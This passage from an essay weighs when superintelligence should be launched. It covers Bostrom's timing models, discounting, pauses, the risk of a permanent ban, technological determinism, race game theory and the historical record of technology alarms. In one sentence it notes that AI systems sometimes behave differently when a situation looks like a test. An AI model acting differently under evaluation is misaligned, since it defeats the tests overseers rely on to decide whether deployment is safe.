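where p₀ is the AI risk today, ln is the natural logarithm and r is the speed of safety progress, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. If the term in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The formula puts the cut-off a little under 19%, because it compounds continuously and counts the ordinary years that people enjoy while they wait. The waits listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* agree with the rough example: 9.4 years from a risk of 50%, and only 8.1 months from 20%.

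Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, while progress in between favours the longest waits. If the risk starts at 50% and research halves it every year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because the risk soon becomes low. If research cuts the risk by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because people would die during the wait for a tiny improvement in safety.

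About 170,000 people die each day, so about 560 million would die during a nine-year delay. But if the delay cut the risk of extinction from 50% to 20%, it would save 2.4 billion of the people alive today in expectation. A long delay can therefore be right even for someone who cares only about the living.

The model also makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it would be. About 170,000 people die each day worldwide, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the population. Bostrom's 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year. His figure gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are fairly young and will die late. With the actual death rate, the cut-off in the example falls from about 19% to between 6% and 7%. It would rise again as today's population aged, but the best wait from 50% would still be well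 over a decade.

### Valuing later years less

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Economists represent this with a *discount rate*. At 3% a year, a remaining life of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of present life, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice then drops from 97% to 44%, because the distant centuries that made the gamble attractive now count for very little.

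If life after a successful launch is also better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. Bostrom's results for an AI risk that starts at 50% show how much these assumptions matter.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait without discounting | With 3% discounting | With 3% discounting and life twice as good after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once |
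| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Bostrom describes modest delays as a robust pattern. This holds in the lower rows, where the answer hardly changes when the assumptions do. In the top row, the answer goes from launching at once to never launching and back again, depending on how impatient people are and how good they expect the future to be. Nobody can measure the second. So the advice is reliable if safety research goes quickly but nearly useless if it goes slowly, and nobody knows which to expect.

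To allow for people who would refuse the coin flip, he also assumes that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before. He uses a mild version of this assumption, based on studies of how people value their health. Combined with the other assumptions in the last column, it lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4. A patient much more afraid of losing the life they have would wait longer.

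### Who gains from haste

The best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may have a few years left, and would reasonably accept a high risk for a chance at rejuvenation. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so a year's delay exposes that person to almost no extra danger. People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable.

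Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since old and sick people can't wait for better odds. Poor people can also expect to die sooner on average than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations.

The argument is weaker for anyone who thinks that about 70 years is a full life, and that dying at 30 is a different kind of misfortune from dying at 90. On that view, the young have the most to lose from a bad launch because the old have already had a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the pain and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month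 of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

### Moving quickly, then pausing

In the simplest timing model, safety research progresses steadily. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once a superintelligent system exists but before anyone uses it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones, and could use its abilities in their work. They would soon solve the easiest problems, so the gains would shrink.

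In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. If the risk began at 50%, the best pause would last 1.3 years, which would reduce the risk to about 26%. A pause of less than four months would be enough if the risk began at 5%, but it should last over six years if the risk began at 80% or more.

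Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In another version of the model, the length of the pause depends on repeated tests, and researchers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision. The model also assumes that a dangerous system can't disguise itself during tests, which is doubtful now that AI systems sometimes behave differently when a situation looks to them like a test.

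The "swift" half of the advice is much more questionable than the "slow" half. Suppose that superintelligence is ten years away, that its risk would be 50% today, and that safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. In Bostrom's model, it would be better to get the system immediately, if possible, and launch it after a 1.3-year pause, at a risk of 26%. Going at the normal speed and then pausing for the same time would reduce the risk to 16%. But with today's actual death rate, the slower course would leave an average of about 6.3 billion of today's people alive after the launch, compared with about 6.0 billion for the faster one. The faster course is better only if people discount the later years or are very eager for a better life.

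The plan also requires developers to stop when they would give up the most by stopping. *AI Pause: The Case for ASAP* argues for pausing now partly for this reason. It argues that a first pause would set up the processes needed for later ones, and that nobody should attempt the most important pause without practice. Bostrom worries that people will instead conclude an early pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Both views are guesses about politics, but the practice argument seems stronger if the early pause is short and has a clear purpose, because people could then point to what it achieved.

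### When the benefit is wealth

The benefit in Bostrom's paper is mainly longer life, while in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, it is mainly greater wealth. Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

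A simple version with round numbers shows why. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. Society can switch the AI off at any time and keep what it has gained. Economists use γ (gamma) to measure how fast extra consumption loses value. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of another dollar to them falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

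| γ | Best time to run the AI | Consumption by then, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

When γ is 1, each year of growth adds 0.1 to the value of a year of life, which starts at 6. Each year also brings an expected loss of 1% of that value. The growth is worth the risk until the value reaches 10, after 40 years, when the expected loss equals the 0.1 gain. When γ is 2, the value can never rise above 7, however rich people get. Even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only about 14%, because a 14% chance of losing 7 cancels the gain from 6 to 7.

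Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, because they have different amounts to gain. A family that cannot afford food could gain a great deal from economic growth, but people who already live well would be risking their lives mostly for luxuries such as a second house.

Longer life does not lose its value in the same way. In the example with γ at 2, doubling the years people have left would raise the highest acceptable risk from 14% to 57%. Bostrom notes that Jones likewise found people should tolerate much more danger if AI also reduces mortality. Most of the case for taking a large gamble therefore comes from medicine, and higher economic growth adds little for people in rich countries.

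### Counting future generations

The main reason to be more patient comes from Bostrom's own earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which looked at delays in technology from the impersonal view. A delay loses value because people could have used the time to build a larger and better civilisation, but even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes an existential catastrophe less likely. If a flourishing civilisation could last a billion years, it would lose 1% of its future to a delay of ten million years. Reducing the risk of extinction by just over one percentage point would make up for that loss.

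Even on the impersonal view, waiting should end at some point, because something else could destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, compares the risk from AI with the background risk of extinction. In one of his examples, the AI risk falls by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year. The trade-off is the same as the heart patient's, except that the danger of waiting is now human extinction rather than one person's death. Waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk falls to about 1%, which takes 37 years from a starting risk of 50%.

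Given the same initial danger and the same safety research, Bostrom's model therefore supports launching when the danger is about 20%, while this one supports launching when it is about 1%. Binder points out that people who care mainly about their own survival will take larger risks than is best for humanity. This may be a problem even if AI developers are honest and competent, because some of them may badly want to live to see the result.

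There are serious reasons to hold a person-affecting view. Nobody suffers from never having been born, and many people think it is more important to help those who exist than to create more happy people. But the strict version of the view implies that if everyone alive lived a long and happy life and nobody had children, the resulting end of humanity would be nothing to regret. Most people would probably disagree, and they can think a 20% risk is far too high without valuing each possible future person as much as a living one.

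### Consent, children and the promise of a long life

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström regards Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, but in *Full speed ahead!* he calls the position in Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. He correctly points out that the paper's conclusion can be to launch at once even at a 95% risk of total disaster. Without discounting, however, this happens only if safety research achieves nothing, so that waiting would not help.

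Häggström's best objection is about consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though not every person, since that would amount to a ban. The comparison with surgery supports him. A surgeon who thinks an operation is in a patient's interest still needs the patient's consent, and a patient who agrees doesn't expose everyone else to the risk. With superintelligence, an 80-year-old who wants to take the risk would also be taking it for a five-year-old.

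A defender of Bostrom could reply that delay also has victims who did not consent. If most people are young and healthy, they may vote to wait while the old and sick die. These deaths matter, but they are not equivalent to deaths in a failed launch, because they result from illnesses that nobody gave the victims rather than from something others chose to build.

Häggström also thinks that Bostrom has misjudged what living people want. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the guess is plausible. Bostrom does consider people's love for their families, but he argues that its effects roughly cancel out, because old people would want to wait longer for their grandchildren's sake, while young people would want AI soon enough to save their parents and grandparents.

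That reply deals with affection between people who are alive now, but overlooks the wish that the world should go on after one's own death. A parent can accept dying at 85 partly because their children will outlive them, and extinction would take away that consolation. This wish lowers the risk worth accepting even if only the interests of living people count. If someone cares about humanity's survival as much as about 1,400 years of their own life, the highest risk they should accept in the now-or-never choice drops from 97% to 49%. If they care about it ten times that much, the limit falls below 9%.

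A very long life is uncertain too. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected Americans to live only ten years longer with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. If people alive today gained those ten years in full, the now-or-never threshold would be 20%. The panel was not asked to assume superintelligence, so Bostrom could object that its forecasts are too low for his case. But people who doubt that ageing will be cured often doubt the catastrophe as well, so it would be a mistake to combine one group's optimism about medicine with the other's low estimate of the danger.

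Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than ten years do now. Someone who accepts his reasoning therefore has a strong reason to fund research on ageing, with or without more limited AI. His models also treat death as the worst outcome. A permanent dictatorship might be worse for the people living under it, and including that possibility would lower every threshold.

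Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a *motte-and-bailey*, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that this follows from a particular moral view. The charge is partly fair. Bostrom states his restriction to that view in the subtitle, the introduction and the conclusion, and working out what one assumption implies is normal in philosophy. But he also writes, without that restriction, that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and readers will remember that sentence longer than the restriction.

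### Whether a pause could become permanent

All these calculations assume that a society that waits will eventually launch. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that it might not. In wolajacy's view, steadily improving computer chips and rapidly growing investment drive AI forward, and the investment depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum, investors would leave, and restarting would be difficult. wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

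*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* makes a political version of the argument, that there is a considerable chance a pause would turn into a ban with no end date. It gives the example of human cloning, where nobody knows whether the bans will ever be lifted. Bostrom adds a psychological explanation. A swimmer at the edge of cold water can decide to go in after one more minute, then decide the same thing every minute after that. The people in charge of a launch might do the same, especially if they are always healthy enough to benefit from waiting. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless a single country or an international body controlled the timing.

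In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), who led the survey of AI researchers, says she thinks the risk that AI development would never restart after a pause is low. She compares people who worry about this to a person on fire who objects to being put out because they might never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, she argues, people will not forget about it. She also questions why today's society should trust itself so much more than its successors to make the decision.

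We can weigh the risk that a delay becomes permanent against the benefit of waiting. In Bostrom's example, launching at once at 50% risk gives each living person a 50% chance of reaching the long life. Waiting 9.4 years raises that to about 64%, even after allowing for those who die first, so waiting is better if the chance that the delay becomes permanent is below about 22%. For someone who cares only about whether humanity reaches a good future, the limit is about 39%. But if the AI risk is already down to 20%, waiting gains a living person almost nothing, and even a small chance of a permanent ban is a good reason not to wait.

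Grace's argument is stronger when the danger is high. The investment argument explains why a restart might be slow, but chips would keep improving during the pause, making each later attempt cheaper than the last. This suggests the delay would be long but not permanent. A ban with strong international enforcement could last much longer, because no country would be free to restart alone.

Even a temporary pause could also do harm. Bostrom warns that it might push AI work into secret programmes, or into military ones if governments exempted national security. Chips and algorithms might improve while the largest projects stood still, which could make progress dangerously sudden when the pause ended. He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra care, since that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He put that lead at a few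 months when he wrote the paper, which is shorter than many of the pauses that come out best in his models.

Bostrom says that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. In an introductory note, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that the best date, all things considered, would depend on other important factors. The paper assumes that one person can set the launch date, and it leaves out subjects such as the moral status of digital minds. It also leaves out the impersonal view, which Bostrom had planned to analyse but set aside for future work that he says might never get done.

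## The argument that useful technologies always get built

Bostrom's models assume somebody can choose when to launch superintelligence. Supporters of *technological determinism* doubt that anyone has that choice. They think physical constraints and competition largely determine which technologies people develop.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies, including AI that replaces human workers entirely, in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides. They expect AI that only assists people to lose out eventually, because a worker with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms.

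The writers founded Mechanize, a company that is trying to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They are building the technology they call inevitable, which is a good reason to check their argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

### The evidence from history

People often invent the same thing at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the modern method of making aluminium in 1886, without knowing of each other's work. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person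 were the ones that needed special explanation. Barnett and colleagues see something similar in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

These cases are good evidence that few inventions depend on one person. If Bell had given up, people would still have had telephones soon afterwards. Likewise, if one AI company stops, the others will probably continue. But Bell and Gray both wanted to build a telephone, and nobody was trying to stop them. Their filings show that a telephone was possible in 1876, but not that people would have adopted it if they had thought it might kill them.

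The second kind of evidence comes from isolated civilisations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farms, cities laid out on a grid, the concept of zero, money, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

In *Technocalvinism*, a 2025 reply to the essay, Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed barrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry packs instead of pulling carts. He may overestimate how useful a cart is in the mountains. Even so, people can know about a technology for centuries and manage without it. Drago has a commercial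 interest too, since he cofounded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to help workers compete with automation.

Barnett and colleagues also describe three failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchies tried to control printing through licences and censorship in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, but Protestantism kept growing. Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which had a built-in way for the government to read messages. That effort collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

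In each case the technology already existed, and the government wanted some people to have it. Britain wanted to keep its machines to itself, not to do without them. These failures suggest that a useful invention is hard to contain once people have it, but they are much weaker evidence that its invention cannot be postponed. A trained AI model is a computer file, so it could spread as encryption software did. Anyone who wants to hold back a dangerous model would therefore do better to act before someone trains it.

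### What the essay claims about delay

Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held some technologies back. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do the same job for a similar price, and that human cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much of an advantage. They regard nuclear weapons as the real test, because nothing else could replace them and many countries built them. But most countries did not build them, and the University of Michigan School of Information credits a treaty with keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries to eight or nine.

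Their final claim is narrower than the comparison with a stream suggests. They say that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", although people may be able to delay it or regulate its use.

The difference matters a great deal to a government worried about falling behind. Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and AI raises growth from 2% a year to 20%. If one country adopts AI two years after the other, its economy will be about 28% smaller than its rival's when it starts, and the percentage gap will then stay the same. If it refuses AI for 25 years, its rival's economy will be 58 times as large. A government could probably accept the first result but not the second. Even a two-year delay could be too long if the leader used that time to build a weapon that nobody could resist.

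Drago objects that the narrower claim cannot be disproved. A determinist can say that any technology people built early had overwhelming advantages and that any technology they left alone did not. To make the claim testable, someone would have to list the technologies with overwhelming advantages before checking which ones people built.

Penicillin could reasonably go on such a list. According to *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. This was even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year and nobody was deliberately holding penicillin back. Eleven years is short by historical standards, so the delay is consistent with the claim that useful technologies arrive eventually, but it counts against the essay's statement that invention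 follows quickly once the conditions are right.

Grace also gives an example of deliberate delay. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban may well have been a terrible decision, but it shows that a regulator can delay something valuable for decades, even when the need is great. Grace suspects that people tend to treat any economic incentive as infinitely strong, when real incentives are limited and other concerns can outweigh them.

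Barnett and colleagues' appeal to engineers also makes sense only if delay is possible. They want engineers to help bring full automation sooner, because they expect it to produce medical cures and enormous wealth. This implies that engineers could delay it by refusing to join. The important question is then whether sooner is better, and the essay spends only a few sentences on it. Drago notes that earlier in 2025 Barnett estimated about a one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below survival level within 20 years. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government support or charity. They would then depend on institutions that no longer needed their work.

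### Older theories of why technologies arrive

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a more careful version of the idea that useful technologies always get built, called the *technological completion conjecture*. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain all the "important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could give them. Bostrom argues that neglected technologies become easier to develop as instruments and general knowledge improve, until even a tiny project can succeed or people reach the same capability by a different route.

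Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to achieve, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed. He also says someone can find the general idea plausible without thinking it strictly true.

The conjecture gives no date, so it allows for a long delay, and people may not use a capability once they have it. Bostrom adds that the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, which research funding can change. Someone could accept the conjecture and still want to develop defences against engineered viruses before developing AI that could help design such viruses.

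The conjecture also does not explain why people would adopt a technology that most of them would rather avoid. Allan Dafoe, who wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, offered an explanation in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Responding to the old argument that technology opens a door but does not force anyone through it, he said that military and economic competition forces people through. A group can ignore a new technology until another group gains an advantage from it, but then it must adopt the technology too or risk losing its resources to the other group.

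Dafoe thinks this also explains why historians disagree about determinism. Historians who study one invention closely find people arguing over designs and making choices. Wars are rare enough that military pressure may hardly appear in their accounts. But over several centuries wars are common, and societies that fell behind have often had to change or lost out to stronger ones.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the country's rulers gathered its gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan then did without firearms for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon and said he would return with more. Over the next 15 years Japan went through a revolution, and its new leaders set out to learn everything they could from the West.

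Japan shows both restraint and its limits. Foreign competition ended its isolation, but only after two centuries, during which the sea gave Japan protection that few countries have. Perry could threaten Japan because other countries had gone on improving their weapons. If they had all accepted the same limits, he would have had no advantage. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined and that people share more of a global culture than they did 100 or 300 years ago. Grace notes that quite different countries have taken similar approaches to cloning and genetically altering people without an explicit agreement.

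Competition also spreads a technology only if it helps the first group to adopt it, which a superintelligence that nobody could control would not.

### Counting bans

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology and a founding editor of *Wired*, looked for every large-scale technology ban of the past thousand years to find out how long people have managed to keep technologies out. He described the results in *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), a post on his blog, The Technium. He found about 40 official bans on specific technologies by a nation, religious group or culture, leaving out bans by individuals or small localities. They included bans on guns in Japan for a century (half of Dafoe's figure), on ocean-going ships in Ming China for three centuries and on silk reeling in Italy for 200 years.

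Kelly plotted the length of each ban against the year it began and found that later bans were shorter. He concluded that bans only postpone technologies, because a technology that one country forbids will thrive in another and eventually return. He accepted that postponement can be useful if something better comes along in the meantime.

The chart is seriously flawed because it includes only bans that had ended. Suppose bans have always lasted anywhere from 1 to 100 years, with every length equally likely. On a chart drawn in 2006, bans from 1906 would have lasted about 50 years on average, but bans from 1986 would seem to have lasted only about 10, because any that lasted more than 20 years would still be in force and so missing from the chart. Recent bans would look shorter even though nothing had changed. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when some cases are more likely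 to be observed than others. Bans may also really be getting shorter, since people replace technologies faster than they used to, but the chart cannot show by how much.

Kelly's method also misses cases where people hold back without an official ban, as when scientists refuse to do an experiment or investors avoid an unpopular industry. Heavy regulation can have much the same effect as a ban. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that heavy regulation has stopped progress in single industries, including American nuclear power, while the rest of society kept advancing.

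### What people can do with a delay

Grace thinks huge efforts to slow AI might gain only a couple of years, but that this could be well worth having. Researchers would have more time to work on safety, relations between governments might improve, and the public might change its mind, as it did very quickly about Covid in February 2020. One year of delay might therefore lead to more. Relations between governments could equally get worse.

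How a technology arrives can matter even if its arrival is certain. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize from a self-described technological determinist, illustrates this with the end of British rule. It argues that the United States, Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent eventually, because Britain was too small to govern them forever. But Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. The reply also accepts that slowing technology can kill people, and gives self-driving cars as an example of a technology that should be hurried.

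Drago wants to use the time to develop alternatives. Governments subsidised renewable energy when it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, and costs fell as companies produced more of it. He hopes AI that assists workers could improve in the same way. He also argues that a small number of skilled researchers drive AI progress, so they could redirect it by working on something else. They have less power to do so now that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

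Dafoe supports some efforts of this kind, including AI safety research, which he compares to inventing the seat belt before the car. But he doubts people can often steer technology. They would need to find two workable paths and then predict the long-term consequences of each. The first step alone is so hard that anyone who could do it reliably would have an excellent business. He also thinks people exaggerate how far early choices determine which technology wins. The case for a general delay does not depend on whether people can steer technology, because they can use extra time for safety work without knowing which kind of AI will win.

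Determinists also tend to assume that humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it is now. Better ways to negotiate and check agreements might improve cooperation. Dafoe describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which an AI system read people's views on a political question and wrote a statement of common ground better than the human mediators did. But agreeing on a statement is much easier than agreeing to give up a military advantage. Better cooperation would also come too late if it took 100 years to develop and advanced AI arrived in five.

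### When racing is the best reply

People who make the competitive claim often assume that a country should race if its rival does. A simple game with made-up numbers shows when this is true. Two countries must each decide whether to race to build advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 8 points, and if both race, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 4. If there is a catastrophe, each country loses 100 points, whoever causes it.

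If there is no danger, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if the other holds back, and 6 instead of 4 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 6, although they would each have got 8 if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which the choices that are best for each side separately leave both worse off.

Now suppose that racing can cause a catastrophe. If the other country holds back, racing alone with a risk p is worth

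10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p.

This is more than 8 only if p is below about 1.8%. If the other country is already racing and creating a risk q, joining in adds a further risk d. Racing is then better than holding back if

6 − 106 × (q + d) > 4 − 104 × q,

which means that d must be below (2 − 2q)/106. That is about 1.9 percentage points if q is close to zero, and 1.7 if q is 10%. So racing is the best reply only while a country's own racing adds less than about two percentage points to the shared risk.

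| Average result for a country | No risk | Each racer adds 1 point of risk | Each racer adds 3 points of risk | Risk is 10% with one racer or two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| It races alone | 10 | 8.9 | 6.7 | −1.0 |
| Both race | 6 | 3.9 | −0.4 | −4.6 |
| It holds back while the other races | 4 | 3.0 | 0.9 | −6.4 |

When each racer adds one point of risk, both countries still have a reason to race, even though an enforceable agreement would more than double what each gets. When each adds three points, a country should hold back even if it knows its rival is racing. In the last column, a second racer adds no danger, so each country does best by copying the other. Both will hold back if they expect restraint and race if they expect a race, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether they trust each other.

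Grace found the same three patterns with different numbers, and built a more detailed model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, a rival puts everything into speed, and AI that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom. If the other side puts everything into safety, it loses any chance of being first, but the rival benefits from half of its safety work. Full effort on safety is still the better choice, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a chance of winning with unsafe AI. Grace says her models are probably not very good and that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the advice.

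The limit of two percentage points depends on how bad losing would be. Some people fear that a rival government would use advanced AI to dominate everyone else. If losing were worth −50 instead of 4, a country with a racing rival should race unless racing added about 50 percentage points of risk. Grace doubts that a rival's victory would usually be so much worse, since people from different countries might use an aligned AI to build similarly good futures. Some of her friends reply that a foolish winner could make its mistakes permanent.

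If racing adds at least 1.8 points of risk, even a country that fears losing that much should race only if its rival is racing too. Such a country therefore has a lot to gain from being able to check what its rival is doing.

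## The argument that pushing forward has worked so far

How reckless an AI race looks depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Anyone who thinks the chance is close to zero has little reason to hold back. On its inductive reading, the precedent objection is a reason to think the chance is that low, because people have worried about new technologies for centuries, developed them anyway, and ended up far better off.

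Around 1800, roughly four in ten children worldwide died before the age of five, and life expectancy was about 30. Today about one child in 25 dies that young, and life expectancy is above 70. Most people in 1800 lived in what we would now call extreme poverty, compared with about one in ten today. Technology was not the only cause, but it is hard to see how these gains could have happened without vaccines, clean water and artificial fertiliser. Even Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper about inventions that might destroy civilisation, calls the effect of human creativity so far "overwhelmingly positive".

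### False alarms and the victims of caution

Many past alarms look ridiculous now. Calestous Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016) describes nine innovations, including coffee, that met fierce resistance over six centuries. In 1511 the governor of Mecca called for all coffee houses to close because he feared they would breed revolt, and anyone caught drinking or selling coffee faced a beating, according to the coffee news site Sprudge. After coffee reached Europe, a winemaker in Marseilles helped a student write a thesis on whether it was harming the city's inhabitants.

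Margarine had a similar reception in the United States. Opponents accused it of causing sterility, stunted growth and male baldness, according to Harvard's announcement of the book, *Why important innovations stall; understanding obstacles to change is key to future* (2016). By 1898, 32 of the 45 states restricted the colouring of margarine, and some required makers to dye it pink, according to the Science History Institute. The Supreme Court struck down the pink laws that year. The dairy industry then persuaded Congress to tax coloured margarine at ten cents a pound, 40 times the rate for white.

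Juma argues that people resist loss rather than novelty itself. Dairy farmers stood to lose customers to margarine, and claiming that it caused baldness was a respectable way to defend their income. This is a good reason to ask who profits from an alarm, but the question is less helpful with AI, where some of the loudest warnings come from people who run AI companies.

Caution can also cause deaths, as the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines may have done. Nobody knows how many people a vaccine would have saved, and people harmed by the lack of a treatment rarely find out. Juma made a related criticism, quoted in Bates's (2016) review of the book, that regulators often examine the risks of a new product without comparing them to the risks of what people already use.

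These losses are real, but the list of false alarms leaves out warnings that were correct. In the 1920s doctors warned that lead in petrol would poison the public. They were right, but companies sold it anyway, and the last country to allow it in cars stopped only in 2021. Margarine's critics were wrong about baldness, but many later margarines contained trans fats, and researchers did not establish until the 1990s that these raise the risk of heart disease. Coffee and margarine also could not have ended civilisation, so people could ignore the alarms and see what happened.

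Bates wondered whether future generations would be bemused by his worries about AI. Juma was less sure that the pattern would hold. He said in The Conversation's *When people become innovation's greatest threats* that AI and other emerging technologies were likely to differ in kind from past ones, because large parts of society had enough time to adjust to those.

### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

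The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known version of the inductive argument about AI in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (March 2023). He argues that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea what changes they would bring. Printing helped produce the scientific revolution, but also the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He says anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing and fire.

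Cowen concludes that the right attitude to predictions of AI doom is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also warns that people can talk themselves into pessimism. It is easier to describe how something might be destroyed than how a complicated society will hold together, so the longer someone reasons about the far future, the worse it looks. He still supports alignment research and has funded some.

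One objection is that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen replies that staying on the ground is not an option. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people might as well get some benefit from the change. AI could extend America's lead and help with other existential risks. He sees no prospect of an international agreement, and no benefit in waiting for China to face the alignment problem instead.

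The warning about pessimism is fair, and the printing press shows that a technology can cause terrible upheaval and still be worth having. But if nobody can foresee the results of AI, that uncertainty gives Cowen no reason to expect the good to outweigh the bad considerably, as he does. His expectation has to come from the historical record.

Many unlikely scenarios can also add up to a substantial risk. If there were a thousand separate ways for AI to go disastrously wrong, each with a chance of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 9.5%. Some dangers are also easier to predict than a technology's long-term effects. A reader commenting on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* points out that engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down even if they don't know how nuclear power will eventually change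 the world.

Cowen's point about the end of stability supports being ready for change, but not any particular pace of AI development. Even if change is unavoidable, people can still ask for AI to be checked for safety first.

### What surviving twenty gambles can prove

Suppose that humanity has taken 20 gambles with dangerous technologies, that each had the same chance p of ending in a global catastrophe, and that the results were independent. The chance of surviving all of them is

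(1 − p)²⁰.

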